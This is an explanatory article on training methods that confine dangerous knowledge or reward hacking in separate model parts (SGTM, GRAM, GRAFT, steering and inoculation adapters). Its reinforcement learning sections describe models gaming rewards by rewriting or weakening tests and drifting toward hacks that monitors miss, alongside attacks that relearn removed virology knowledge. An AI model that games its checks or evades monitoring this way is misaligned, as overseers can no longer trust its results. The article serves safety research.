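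SGTM's biology loss also fell faster than the weak filter's early in fine-tuning, before the two curves met. The team infers that the model had lost some of its biology knowledge only superficially. If so, part of SGTM's lead over filtering in the first table comes from suppressing knowledge rather than removing it, and its more durable removal is about equal to a weak filter's. That is still a strong result for a model trained on every biology article.

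### GRAM's compute ratio

To calculate the compute ratio, Roland and colleagues record the ordinary model's loss on each domain at about 100 points during training and fit the curve

L(s) = A · (s + s₀)^−α

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. Solving for s gives the step at which the ordinary model had a given loss ℓ:

s(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

The compute ratio is this number for the tested model divided by the same number for the fully trained ordinary model. The curve sets no lower limit on loss, so a model with a lower loss than the ordinary one gets a ratio above 1.

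Small differences in loss can produce large differences in the ratio. With illustrative values of s₀ = 0 and α = 0.1, the ratio is the ordinary model's loss divided by the tested model's loss, raised to the tenth power. A loss 5% higher than the ordinary model's gives a ratio of 0.61, and a loss 10% higher gives 0.39.

The ratio and SGTM's penalty come from different curves, one following a single model through training and the other connecting results from models of several sizes. On Wikipedia, a filtered model knew about as much of the removed material as an ordinary model does after 4 or 5% of its training. On the children's stories used for GRAM, the equivalent was 78%. Each project's scores are therefore best compared with those of the filtered models in the same experiment.

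### Story topics that switch on and off

In the first GRAM test, Roland and colleagues trained a 26-million-parameter model on 2 million synthetic children's stories sorted into 48 topics. They gave four topics a module each and treated the other 44 as general text. They then scored five versions of the model, one with every module deleted and four with a single module kept, and compared these with five separately trained filtered models.

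They also tested three alternatives that take less compute: the LoRA adapters, a full copy of the general model trained on each topic in place of an adapter, and MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible on the unwanted text. The last column of the table gives the ratio on removed topics after 75 steps of fine-tuning on 128 sequences from each topic.

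| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, five models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came within 0.03 of filtering in every column. Fine-tuning undid almost all of MaxEnt's removal, as it had with RMU on Wikipedia. The adapters and full copies appear to remove more than filtering does, but their general scores are also lower because they used part of the fixed computing budget for the later training. Some of their apparent forgetting may therefore be general weakness.

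The effect of deleting a module is easier to see in the stories the models write. One test story opens with a character called Samuel waking to a strange whirring outside his home. When GRAM continued the story with its module for alien stories active, Samuel met a small glowing alien. With that module deleted, he saw tiny robots working in the fields. The filtered model also wrote about a robot.

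Roland and colleagues then raised the number of topics with their own modules from 4 to 20, while keeping those topics' combined share of training at 20%. The general ratio stayed at about 0.88 and the ratio on kept topics at about 0.9. The ratio on removed topics rose modestly within a range of 0.65 to 0.74. The team expected this rise because each module had less text to train on.

### Four dual-use subjects

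The 800-million-parameter model trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of the four domains. The virology data came from a repository of life-science papers, and some of the nuclear physics data came from a repository run by the US Department of Energy. The general text included ordinary scientific papers that the team had processed in the same way. Without them, a model could have scored well on virology papers just by learning how papers are laid out.

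GRAM and the LoRA adapters matched the filtered models closely on general text, on kept domains and on removed ones. With its module on, GRAM's ratio for virology was about 0.98, and the adapter's was about 0.95. In this experiment, the general weights learned from half of the domain batches, although Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes them as frozen whenever the model learns from dual-use text. Deleting the modules still removed about as much knowledge as filtering did.

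The team checked where in single sentences the loss had risen. In a sentence about how herpes simplex virus lies dormant, the model without its virology module was much worse at predicting specialised words such as "latency" and "viral", but about as good as before at predicting ordinary words. Switching the module back on restored its performance on the specialised words.

In the relearning test, the attacker had 512 passages from each removed domain, about half a million tokens, or 1.3% of that domain's training data. The attacker could train on them for up to 200 passes, and the team kept the best result on unseen text. Filtering, GRAM and the adapters resisted relearning about equally well, but MaxEnt lost most of its effect.

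This test is narrower than the one on Wikipedia. It measures how much knowledge an attacker can recover with a small budget, whereas Shilov and colleagues measured the budget needed for full recovery. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power would recover part of the knowledge even from a filtered model.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Most evidence about masking comes from models far smaller than those that companies deploy, so it matters how the results change with model size. Roland and colleagues trained models with 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 million parameters, and with 2 and 5 billion. They increased the general text with model size, from just under 1 billion tokens to 99 billion, and the four domains always added 1%. At each size they compared GRAM and the adapters with a filtered model trained only on general text and virology.

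General performance and virology stayed near the level of the ordinary model. The ratio on the three removed domains fell with all three methods as the models grew, and GRAM and the adapters stayed close to filtering at every size. The team tentatively suggests that a small model improves on a specialist subject mostly by getting better at general language, which a filtered model does too, while a larger model also learns the specifics, which the filtered model lacks.

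One reason to be careful with this trend is that the ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of its own size. In their summary of the work, Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A regulator or developer worried about what a model can help someone do would care about the absolute level.

The removed subjects also became harder to recover as the models grew, but the attacker had half a million tokens at every model size. That was about a fifth of the text each domain had contributed to training at 50 million parameters, and about 0.2% at 5 billion. The team acknowledges that part of the added resistance therefore comes from the attacker having less data relative to the training text.

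The results for the two largest model sizes come from one run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's virology score jumped above the trend. The team attributes this to a change in how the code added up gradients, which made the modules learn better while the amount of extra domain text they received stayed the same.

### Sixteen versions from one training run

Developers already restrict access to dangerous knowledge by training models to refuse, running classifiers over requests and answers, and vetting users. Refusals and classifiers leave the knowledge in the model. Vetting usually applies to whole models, so a user gets either the full model or a weaker one. Roland and colleagues want something closer to the security principle of least privilege, under which each user has only the permissions a task needs.

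Filtering needs a separate training run for each version of the model, so five versions take five times as much training and leave the developer with five models to store and serve. Covering all 16 combinations of GRAM's four modules would take 16 runs. GRAM used the same training computation as one ordinary model, because the team shortened its training slightly to offset the extra weights. The four modules add nearly 200 million parameters, about a quarter of the model's size, but only the modules a user has access to need to run.

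The adapters offer the same savings as long as each user needs a single domain. GRAM performed as well on virology with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, while the adapters performed worse when combined, including on general text. A developer could train a separate adapter for each combination of domains, but four domains have eleven combinations of two or more, and the number roughly doubles with each added domain. GRAM also removes dangerous knowledge better when half of the labels are missing, since the adapters' base model learns whatever the classifier fails to catch.

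A module can be partly on. When the team multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1, performance on its domain rose smoothly with the number, while performance on general text stayed flat. This might suit a user who should have some help with a subject but not the most advanced help, although nobody knows whether running a virology module at half strength limits its answers to the basics or just makes them less reliable.

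The protection depends on who holds the weights. A company that releases a model for download can delete the modules first, so the public never receives them. If the company runs the model on its own computers and stores the modules for users who need them, a thief who steals all the weights also gets the modules.

### What the model loses in performance

One objection to restricting what a model learns is that it will make the model less capable. Frontier developers compete on small differences in ability, so even a modest loss could lead them to reject these methods.

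The measured drop in performance on general text is modest. SGTM's penalty on Wikipedia was 5% of training computation, though Shilov and colleagues elsewhere give 6%. GRAM's general ratio was 0.94 on the stories, compared with 0.96 for filtering. At 800 million parameters, it was close to the ordinary model's. In the test with half of the labels missing, which used a 400-million-parameter model, GRAM's ratio was 0.96 and filtering's was 0.99. In the single run at 200 million parameters with improved handling of gradients, GRAM's was 0.99. Its worst result at the recommended settings was 0.88, in the experiment with up to 20 topics, where restricted topics made up a fifth of all training text. Dangerous science would be a far smaller share of a real corpus.

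How much these losses matter depends on the developer's alternative. For a single model that nobody should be able to ask about virology, filtering is simpler and, with good labels, gives better general performance for the same computation. Accepting a 5% penalty brings little benefit in that case unless the classifier misses a lot. For several versions with different permissions, the alternative to GRAM is several training runs, and a loss of a few percent is small by comparison.

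The losses are larger in subjects close to the removed one, with a 38% penalty on medicine, chemistry and earth science. The people most likely to notice are doctors and chemists, whose questions have little to do with weapons. SGTM also weakened the full model's biology before ablation, which makes that model less useful to trusted users. GRAM mostly avoids this, but it trained the model on each domain's text three or four times as often as the text's share of the corpus, which meant training on less general text.

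Some drawbacks don't appear in the loss. Roland and colleagues say that building GRAM into a production system would take significant effort and add complexity that frontier developers may prefer to avoid. Cloud and colleagues found that routing is sensitive to the choice of tokens, layers and mask weights, which is a problem for a company that trains one very large model and can't try many settings.

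### Limits of the evidence

Every result in these three projects measures a model's loss, or how well it predicts the next token. Roland and colleagues note that loss strongly predicts performance on practical tasks but may be an incomplete measure. Shilov and colleagues say that their models were too small for meaningful scores on WMDP, a standard test of weapons-related knowledge, so they had to rely on loss and on harmless stand-ins such as Wikipedia biology. They add that biology made up about 4% of their corpus, which is probably more than the share of dangerous text in real training data, and that their architecture was simpler than that of many current models.

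None of the teams turned a masked model into an assistant. Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback would strengthen or weaken the separation. Both normally update the general weights, so training conversations that touch on viruses could put back some knowledge that ablation wouldn't remove, unless the developer labels and masks those conversations too.

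Anthropic is not sure it will ever use GRAM in its production models. The largest GRAM model had 5 billion parameters, and the team has not checked whether the trends continue at frontier scale.

### Knowledge that does not separate

A better method or a larger experiment might settle those questions, but entanglement may not have a solution. Two abilities are entangled when they depend on the same knowledge. Cloud and colleagues give the example of general biology, which includes much of what someone would need to build a biological weapon. If only the texts about weapons were filtered out, a model might still be able to work out the missing information, and filtering out everything related would leave it useless for biology.

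They argue that routing could in principle do better than filtering, because it can confine a narrower set of abilities than a filter can delete. They claim only a more efficient trade-off, and say that removing an ability may necessarily harm whatever is entangled with it. The Wikipedia results support this limited claim. SGTM removed more biology than the strict filter and did less harm to medicine and chemistry, but the harm was still large. Anthropic also says that some dual-use knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate the two cleanly.

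Suppose a dangerous procedure requires ten pieces of knowledge, eight found in ordinary textbooks and two only in specialist papers. A perfect mask removes those two, so the model can still help only if it can derive them from the other eight. Stronger models are better at such derivations. Relearning tests don't measure this ability, only how fast a model regains knowledge it was trained on.

A model can use dangerous information placed in its prompt even if it never learned it. O'Brien and colleagues found this weakness in filtering, and Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to share it. When Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues posted their work on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can learn continually or derive missing knowledge. A reply in the thread said it would make misuse more expensive, because an attacker might have to feed the model millions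 of tokens of virology. A developer who runs the model on its own servers could also notice such a prompt and stop it, but not if the model's weights are public and attackers can run it themselves.

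## Removing reward hacking with a monitor that misses some of it

Reward hacking is a disposition, and the skills behind it are mostly ones the developer wants to keep. For example, computer security research and criminal hacking require similar skills. Cloud and colleagues considered such skills hard to separate but expected the disposition to be easy to confine during training.

The team expected the difficulty to come after ablation. A developer who has deleted knowledge can repair the damage with a little more training, as the team did after deleting the forest stories. If the developer has deleted a disposition, more training could bring the unwanted behaviour back, so the model has to work as soon as the forget parameters are gone. It must also handle situations that the deleted part used to handle, even though the remaining parts may have had little training on them.

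### How a penalty favours the hacks it misses

The documents that a classifier misses in pretraining are a fixed share of the corpus, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its own training data, so a kind of hack that the monitor misses can start out rare and come to dominate.

Ward and colleagues use a common algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which this effect is easy to see. The model writes a group of attempts at the same prompt, and the environment, which is the task together with its automatic scoring, gives each attempt a reward r. The algorithm then computes each attempt's advantage:

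a = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In an invented example, a group of four attempts contains an honest failure, an honest success, a hack that the monitor flags and a hack that it misses. The failure earns 0 and the others earn 1. The table shows the advantages before division by the standard deviation with no intervention, with a penalty of 2 on the flagged hack, and under GRAFT, Ward and colleagues' method.

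| Attempt | No intervention | Penalty of 2 | GRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest failure | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.67 |
| Honest success | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Flagged hack | 0.25 | −1.25 | 0.33 |
| Missed hack | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

The penalty lowers the group mean, which triples the advantage of the missed hack. It also raises the standard deviation, so after dividing by that, the advantage increases only from 0.58 to 0.90. The honest success gains just as much, so the outcome depends on which of the two the model produces more often. On a hard task, it may well produce the missed hack more often.

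Penalties do not always end this way. In earlier experiments, which Ward and colleagues cite for the penalty method, a model of 4 billion parameters was trained on programming problems with a loophole in the grading. A penalty prevented the hacking when the monitor was perfect, and also when it was a classifier that read the model's internal activations and was right only about 80% of the time during training. With a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate, the trained models still hacked 15% of the time on average, so the kind of error evidently matters as well as the number of errors. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments and monitors for which penalties fail, and they did not measure how often this happens in practice.

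### A first attempt on a grid

Cloud and colleagues made a first attempt to use labels without putting them into the reward. They trained an agent on a grid where it was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost, but it earned a reward of 1 for reaching either square. Its network of about 273,000 parameters had two parts called experts, one reserved for each square, and a gate that mixed their outputs. On labelled episodes, the gate also learned to choose the expert for the square the agent had reached.

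With the gate fixed on the diamond expert after training, the agent almost never headed for the ghost, but it still walked onto the ghost's square when that lay on the shortest path to the diamond. With 10% of squares under observation, its return was about 0.2 lower than an agent achieved when trained for long enough on fully labelled episodes. The method needed both the masks and the gate. When the gate always mixed the experts equally, they specialised early in training but, on average, later lost their specialisation.

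A later online replication weakens the evidence that routing beats ordinary training. The ordinary agent exploited the gaps in observation only late in training. When the replicators stopped its training at the point where it did best on held-back labelled episodes, it performed about as well as the routed agent in most of their tests. Stopping early requires held-back episodes that represent the situations the agent will meet, which are easy to get on a 5 × 5 grid but harder to get elsewhere.

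### One training step of GRAFT

GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning) applies the idea to language models that have already finished pretraining. Ward and colleagues freeze all the weights of the model and add two adapters beside the MLP in every block. The layer's output becomes

MLP(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x)

where g_R is the retain adapter and g_F is the forget adapter. Each is a small MLP with its own hidden units. Its output matrix starts at zero, so the adapters have no effect until training changes them. In the 8-billion-parameter model, each adapter had 64 hidden units per layer, and the two together added about 0.7% to the number of weights.

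Each training step then runs as follows:

1. With both adapters on, the model writes groups of attempts in the target environment, where it can hack the reward.
2. With only the retain adapter on, as in deployment, the model writes attempts in a separate anchor environment, which resembles the target environment but offers no way to hack.
3. The monitor flags the target attempts that it recognises as hacks. Their rewards stay the same.
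4. The algorithm computes the advantages. Once it has them, the loss is a sum of separate terms, one per attempt, so each attempt can have its own mask.
5. Unflagged attempts update both adapters. Flagged attempts update only the forget adapter, at double strength. Anchor attempts update only the retain adapter.

If N is the number of attempts in the batch and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss summed over a kind of attempt, the gradients for the two adapters are

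g_R = (1/N) · [∇ℓ(unflagged) + 0 · ∇ℓ(flagged) + ∇ℓ(anchor)]

g_F = (1/N) · [∇ℓ(unflagged) + 2 · ∇ℓ(flagged)]

The developer treats unflagged attempts, which may contain missed hacks, the way SGTM treats unlabelled data. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

The monitor determines only which weights an attempt may change. In the invented group, the flagged hack and the missed hack have the same advantage under GRAFT, so switching from one to the other doesn't benefit the model. Keeping the advantages equal requires some further changes to the usual algorithm.

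### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

An unflagged attempt changes two adapters of equal size, while a flagged one changes only the forget adapter. If both updates had normal strength, the full model would learn a flagged hack at about half the speed of a missed one, and training would favour hacks the monitor misses, much as a penalty does. Doubling the forget adapter's update on flagged attempts corrects this. The factor of 2 depends on the adapters having the same number of weights, and Ward and colleagues have not tested unequal ones.

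GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, called the baseline, from each reward. Flagged hacks usually have high rewards, so they raise the baseline. In the invented group, the ordinary baseline of 0.75 gives the three unflagged attempts advantages of −0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to −0.25. The retain adapter never learns from the flagged hack, whose advantage of 0.25 would balance this sum, so on average training would push the adapter away from whatever it had just helped to write. Ward and colleagues found that this made the deployed form of the model unstable. GRAFT therefore takes the mean over unflagged attempts only, which is 0.67 here, and their advantages add up to zero. The standard deviation still includes the flagged attempts.

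In principle, changing the baseline does not change what the model learns on average. Here that is only approximately true, because each unflagged attempt's baseline includes its own reward. If only one attempt in a group is unflagged, its baseline equals its reward and its advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from it, even if it is an honest success.

Adam, the optimiser AdamW is based on, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the usual size of its gradient. This would cancel the effect of masking and doubling. For example, if half of the target attempts are flagged, there are no anchor attempts, and a weight in each adapter has a gradient of 1 on every attempt, masking reduces the average gradient to 0.5 in the retain adapter and doubling raises it to 1.5 in the forget adapter. Adam would divide each average by its own usual size and take a step of 1 in both cases.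 GRAFT instead estimates the usual size from the gradient without routing, which is 1 for both weights. The steps are then 0.5 and 1.5, which add up to the same total as two ordinary steps.

Ward and colleagues also tried LoRA adapters and found that these separated the behaviours less well. They suggest this is because two LoRA adapters on one weight matrix both add to the same matrix, giving W + A₁B₁ + A₂B₂. If each product were a free matrix, the gradient for both would be identical on every example, and both would learn the same thing from every unflagged attempt. Adapters with their own hidden units don't share a gradient in this way. Roland and colleagues had found little difference between the two kinds of adapter, but in their main comparison the routed data always had labels.

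The developer deploys the model only with the forget adapter off, and only the anchor updates depend on what the model writes in that form. Ward and colleagues use these updates to address the difficulty that Cloud and colleagues foresaw, since the updates train the remaining weights alone without teaching them to hack.

### An arithmetic game with an editable test

The main reinforcement learning test used Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, in an environment called Countdown-Code. The model is given a few whole numbers and a target, and must write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It returns both a solution and the test that checks it, and earns the full reward if the solution passes the test, so it can also earn the reward by altering the test or the problem. The monitor caught every case in which the model replaced the test with one that accepts anything,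 but it caught none of the other hacks, such as removing part of the check or substituting an easier problem.

Ward and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on data that made it try hacks more consistently. It then hacked on 4.7% of attempts, including 2.0% of attempts where the hack was of a kind the monitor could catch. They call this the base model and used it as the starting point for comparing all the methods.

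With no intervention, the model learned to replace the test on most attempts. In two of three training runs it collapsed, and its honest solve rate fell far below the base model's. With a reward penalty, it stopped replacing the test and instead removed part of the check on about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference.

Ward and colleagues ranked the trained models, excluding GRAFT, by a score that a developer could observe, the reward minus twice the rate of flagged hacks. The top-ranked model had been trained with the penalty and hacked on 28% of its attempts, but a developer would not have noticed the hacking.

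With GRAFT, the full model replaced the test on up to 38% of attempts. After ablation, the total hack rate was 1.6%, below the base model's 4.7%, and the kinds of hack that the monitor missed did not rise above their starting rates. When the team kept both adapters but let every attempt update both, deleting one still left the model hacking on about 22% of attempts. The two versions had the same structure, anchor updates and learning rate, so this comparison isolates the effect of the masks.

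The model also got better at the game. On a version of the task where hacking is impossible, Ward and colleagues reported that GRAFT gained roughly 16 percentage points over the base model. A table in their appendix gives task performance of 79.2% for GRAFT and 60.2% for the base model, a gain of 19 points. The paper does not define the table's measure or explain why the two gains differ. The table may use a different version of the prompts, but that is a guess. On either figure, GRAFT did about as well as the best of the other methods, and GRAFT without routing matched it. In this experiment, the masks reduced hacking with no visible loss of skill.

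Training only in the anchor environment, which consisted of LeetCode programming puzzles, did not teach hacking but raised arithmetic performance only slightly, so the gain came mostly from the hackable environment. GRAFT without the anchor updates reached 77.8% task performance with a 0.4% hack rate, similar to full GRAFT. Ward and colleagues suspect that longer training would make the anchor updates necessary.

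GRAFT's advantage over other methods depends on how many prompts allow hacking. When only half of the prompts did, and their wording revealed which ones, every method reached about the same honest skill, and inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on both measures. The comparison used eight training runs for GRAFT but only three for each alternative.

The forget adapter learned more than the one hack. The team tested the trained models on two sets of programming problems with a similar format, HumanEval and a hackable version of the LeetCode puzzles. The table shows the hack rates.

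| Model | HumanEval | LeetCode puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| GRAFT before ablation | 8.7% | 39.6% |
| GRAFT after ablation | 1.2% | 9.9% |

On the LeetCode puzzles, the full model mostly cheated by writing the expected answers into its program, which the arithmetic game had not allowed. Deleting the forget adapter removed this hack too. This is some evidence that the adapter held a general disposition to cheat, though the rates varied widely between training runs. The effect also depended on the format. In four of five versions that looked less like the training prompts, the full model's hacking rate was within about 2 points of the base model's, and deleting the adapter lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points.

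### Six small environments

Ward and colleagues then trained SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter model, in six simpler environments. Each gave extra reward for a harmless stand-in for a hack, and the monitor detected some forms of it.

| Task | Stand-in for a hack | What the monitor missed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase once | Repeating it several times | Repeats with other words in between |
| Add two numbers | Adding words such as "indeed" or "actually" | Answers without "indeed" |
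| Sort a list | Copying the list unsorted | Copies with extra symbols between the numbers |
| Answer questions about objects | Adding the same emphasis words | Answers with only "indeed" |
| Answer questions about cities | Adding the same emphasis words | Answers without "indeed" |
| Answer a boss or a student politely | Adding flattery | Answers without "beautiful" |

Only half of the prompts allowed the hack, and the models could learn to tell which ones did. With no intervention, they learned both detectable and undetectable forms of it. Penalties and filtering nearly eliminated the detectable forms but left high rates of the undetectable ones. After ablation, GRAFT's models had rates close to zero for both and performed the task better than the base model. Before ablation, they hacked freely and did not favor the forms that the monitor missed.

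The small model made it hard to find a separate anchor environment, so the team used the target environment itself, sampled with the retain adapter alone, and penalised flagged attempts there. The deployed form of the model therefore trained against the monitor on 128 of the 640 attempts in each step. This was less exposure than the penalty baseline had, but it means the experiment is not a pure test of leaving the monitor out of the reward. In a further experiment, the anchor attempts came from the prompts that allow no hacking. GRAFT's hack rate was zero even with 16 target attempts for every anchor attempt, while penalties failed to eliminate hacking in five of the environments even when half of the data came from anchor prompts. However, the researchers could not rule out that the anchor prompts had produced GRAFT's gains on the tasks.

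GRAFT's lower hack rates came with worse performance on the intended task, often worse than with a reward penalty. Ward and colleagues suggest that, because honest attempts update both adapters, some useful learning ends up in the forget adapter and is lost when that adapter is removed. Leaving out the anchor updates did far more damage here than in the arithmetic game. Task performance fell to nearly zero in two environments and below the base model's level in a third.

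The team also had the monitor flag only a random 50%, 25% or 10% of the hacks it could recognise. GRAFT led to less hacking than penalties at every level, and often kept hacking low even at 10%, but task performance was again often worse.

### Why the missed hacks don't take over

A hack that the monitor misses updates the retain adapter, so GRAFT can work only if such hacks are rare or have little effect on that adapter. Ward and colleagues propose three mechanisms.

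In the first, exploring earns the model no extra reward. If every attempt in a group already earns the full reward of 1 through flagged hacks, a missed hack that also earns 1 has an advantage of zero. This would explain the arithmetic game, where the full model learned to replace the test and the other hacks never spread. It would also explain why a penalty does so badly there, since it removes the reward that kept the model from exploring. But it can't explain why the full model kept producing undetectable hacks throughout training in some environments, or GRAFT's results in supervised fine-tuning, where the training examples are fixed and the model does no exploring.

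The second mechanism is inoculation. The forget adapter already makes missed hacks likely, so there is little left to learn from them. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) supports the general idea in experiments with adapters that were trained and then frozen. An adapter that already carried the unwanted trait suppressed it best, one with an unrelated trait helped less, and a random adapter of the same size barely helped.

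The third mechanism is absorption, in which the forget adapter takes a larger share of each remaining update. Inoculation and absorption could both operate in the small environments, and no experiment has yet distinguished them there. The difference matters for predicting when the method will fail. Protection through lack of exploration should last only as long as the flagged hacks earn as much reward as the missed ones. In the arithmetic game, the monitor caught the most common kind of hack, which also works on every problem. If a monitor missed that kind and caught the rarer ones, the model could earn more reward by switching to the missed kind. The 8-billion-parameter test did not include such a monitor.

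### When GRAFT fails

The researchers found one such failure by swapping the detectable and undetectable forms of the hacks. GRAFT still worked in the city-question and flattery environments, where the monitor still caught a substantial share of the hacks. But in the addition environment, the model trained with GRAFT hacked about 60% of the time. There, what the forget adapter learned from flagged hacks did not carry over to unflagged ones.

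One possible cause is that the monitor flagged too few hacks to learn from. After the exchange, it caught the hacks without "indeed", which made up about a fifth of all hacks in the addition environment before training. But the monitor for questions about objects also caught only about a fifth of the initial hacks, and GRAFT succeeded there. The initial share alone therefore doesn't predict the outcome, and a developer who doesn't know what the monitor misses would have no simple way to foresee it.

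A different failure occurs when the model writes only hacks. In one version of the sorting environment, the team removed the instruction that showed which prompts could be hacked. The model then copied the list on every prompt, even where copying earned no extra reward, so training had no sorted lists to reinforce. GRAFT could not change this because it leaves the reward unchanged. A penalty did slightly better because it made honest sorting worthwhile on more prompts.

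The anchor environment is another weak point, because a developer may not have a related task whose reward the model cannot hack. If a very similar task is available, training on it alone may be enough. On both HumanEval and the LeetCode puzzles, training on only the anchor puzzles gave higher scores than GRAFT (46.4% against 31.3% on LeetCode). Ward and colleagues suggest using easier tasks that people can check for loopholes.

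The researchers see a trade-off between penalties, which can teach a model to evade its monitor, and routing, which can make the model learn less. A developer with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for routing. All the monitors in their reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules with known blind spots. Companies would more likely use a language model as the monitor, and the team has not tested GRAFT with one. Each task also required only a single answer, whereas an agent that takes many steps has more opportunities to cheat in ways that no monitor detects.

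In Ward and colleagues' runs, GRAFT usually took about as many optimiser steps as ordinary reinforcement learning. In some of the small environments, though, training had to continue for longer because the hack rate of the deployed form fell only after the reward had stopped rising.

### Routing without labels

All of these methods need a monitor. A July 2026 blog post, which Ward and colleagues cite as concurrent work, described an experiment meant to do without one. It used a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to some property of the text. To find a direction for hacking, the author averaged the model's activations separately over the hacked and honest solutions in about 20 pairs, then subtracted one average from the other. The author planned to route any attempt whose activations pointed in this direction. The model was Qwen3-4B, trained on programming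 puzzles with a loophole, and the two adapters were LoRA adapters.

In the first experiments, the model did not hack after ablation, but a direction built from the concepts of vampires and werewolves worked equally well. To save time, the author had inserted hacks written by another model into the early training data, while the honest solutions came from the model being trained, so almost any meaningful direction could separate the two models' outputs. Once all the attempts came from the trained model, no steering vector built without labels separated hacks from honest solutions well enough to route them.

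The author then dropped the routing and used the direction only to set the adapters' starting values, with opposite signs in the two halves, hoping the model would learn hacking mainly in the half that already pointed towards it. The full model hacked on 52.9% of attempts. With that half removed, the model hacked on 19.5%, about 63% less often, and solved 17.2% of the problems.

It is unclear how much of this fall the direction caused. With the signs reversed, the remaining model did only slightly worse, hacking on 22% of attempts and solving 15%, and each evaluation used just 32 prompts. Deleting half of the trained weights may remove much of the hacking regardless of their starting values. The method also performs much worse than routing with labels, though it might help against hacks nobody has thought to look for.

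*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) used such directions more successfully by editing the model's activations with them. The directions came from labelled attempts, from gradient-based optimisation, and from cases where the model referred to written rules against reward hacking. The intervention adapts to the situation, so it disturbs the model less than adding the same vector everywhere. It significantly reduced reward hacking in settings with tool use and long contexts, without a comparable loss of ability. Directions found in coding tasks also worked in other domains. Because the method edits activations and does not route gradients, any disposition to hack remains in the weights.

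## Prompts, fixed adapters and routed adapters tested side by side

During training with GRAFT, the forget adapter makes hacking likely, so the adapter the developer will keep has less hacking to learn. An inoculation prompt has the same effect through the input, preventative steering does it by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations, and an inoculation adapter does it by adding a small set of frozen weights. Three groups of researchers have run some of these methods on the same data and measured how much unwanted behaviour each one leaves and how much useful learning it prevents.

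### Steering vectors against inoculation prompts

Preventative steering uses a steering vector v, the difference between the model's average activations on answers that show the unwanted trait and on answers that show its opposite. During training, the developer adds it to one layer's output h at every token:

h̃ = h + ε · v

The number ε sets the strength. After training, the developer stops adding the vector. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025.

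In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared it with inoculation prompting on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained the model on malicious answers to ordinary questions, such as advice on using manipulation to break down someone's resistance. Another language model scored the trained model's answers for malice from 0 to 100.

Inoculation and steering can each be made stronger or weaker, so a fair comparison needs comparable settings. To find them, the team rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters, a harmless trait that a selective method should let the model learn. Without protection, 99.4% of the model's text was in capitals. The team then picked settings that cut this to about half, 54.8% for inoculation (with one of three prompts drawn at random for each example) and 50.8% for steering (with ε = 2). At these settings,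 the malice score fell from 91.9 to 31.5 with inoculation and to 37.5 with steering. A single fixed prompt or a stronger vector prevented nearly all of the malice, but also kept the model from learning to write in capitals.

The methods differed more on a model that was already malicious. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the most extreme data, then continued training it on the same data. Steering left its score 61 points lower than unprotected training did, while inoculation with the three prompts left it only 0.7 points lower. Single fixed prompts worked better than the three together, but in a milder case they lowered the score by only about 5 points, compared with 28 for steering.

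The toy network from the section on input tags suggests a reason. A prompt that brings out the behaviour in full leaves the ordinary weight b unchanged, whereas a steering vector that adds a constant 1.2 overshoots the target of 1, so training lowers b to −0.2. Measurements of the gradient along the trait direction are consistent with this. Inoculation reduced the component towards the trait to nearly zero, and steering reversed it. This is only part of the explanation, because removing that component weakened steering's protection without eliminating it and left inoculation's intact.

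The team also tested whether any fixed cue would work. Replacing the malicious prompts with random sentences left 97% of the unprotected malice score, neutral instructions left 95%, and a random vector of the same length as the steering vector left 98%. Prompts that asked for flattery left 66% on average, but the scores for individual prompts ranged from 12.1 to 84.0. Most of an inoculation prompt's effect therefore comes from its meaning, so it is not an arbitrary control token.

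Grant and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Riché and Warncke's finding that arbitrary prompts can suppress a trait, but part of the conflict is resolved when the test conditions change. When Grant and colleagues tested their protected models with a system prompt different from the one used in training, most of the remaining malice disappeared, and some of the models trained with unrelated cues also became less malicious. Some of what the models learned depended on the training context, but that dependence gave little protection under the original test conditions.

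### Carrying the trait in a frozen adapter

A prompt can inoculate a model only against something the model is able and willing to do when asked. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Warncke and two colleagues avoid this limit by training a LoRA adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait. The developer then freezes this adapter and, with it attached, trains a new adapter on the real data, which shows wanted and unwanted traits together. For deployment, the developer removes the frozen adapter and keeps the new one.

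Unlike GRAFT, this method needs no labels on the real data, but it does need examples of the trait. The examples can come from an unrelated source. Frozen adapters trained on rewritten general conversations suppressed the trait about as well as adapters trained on the same questions as the real data.

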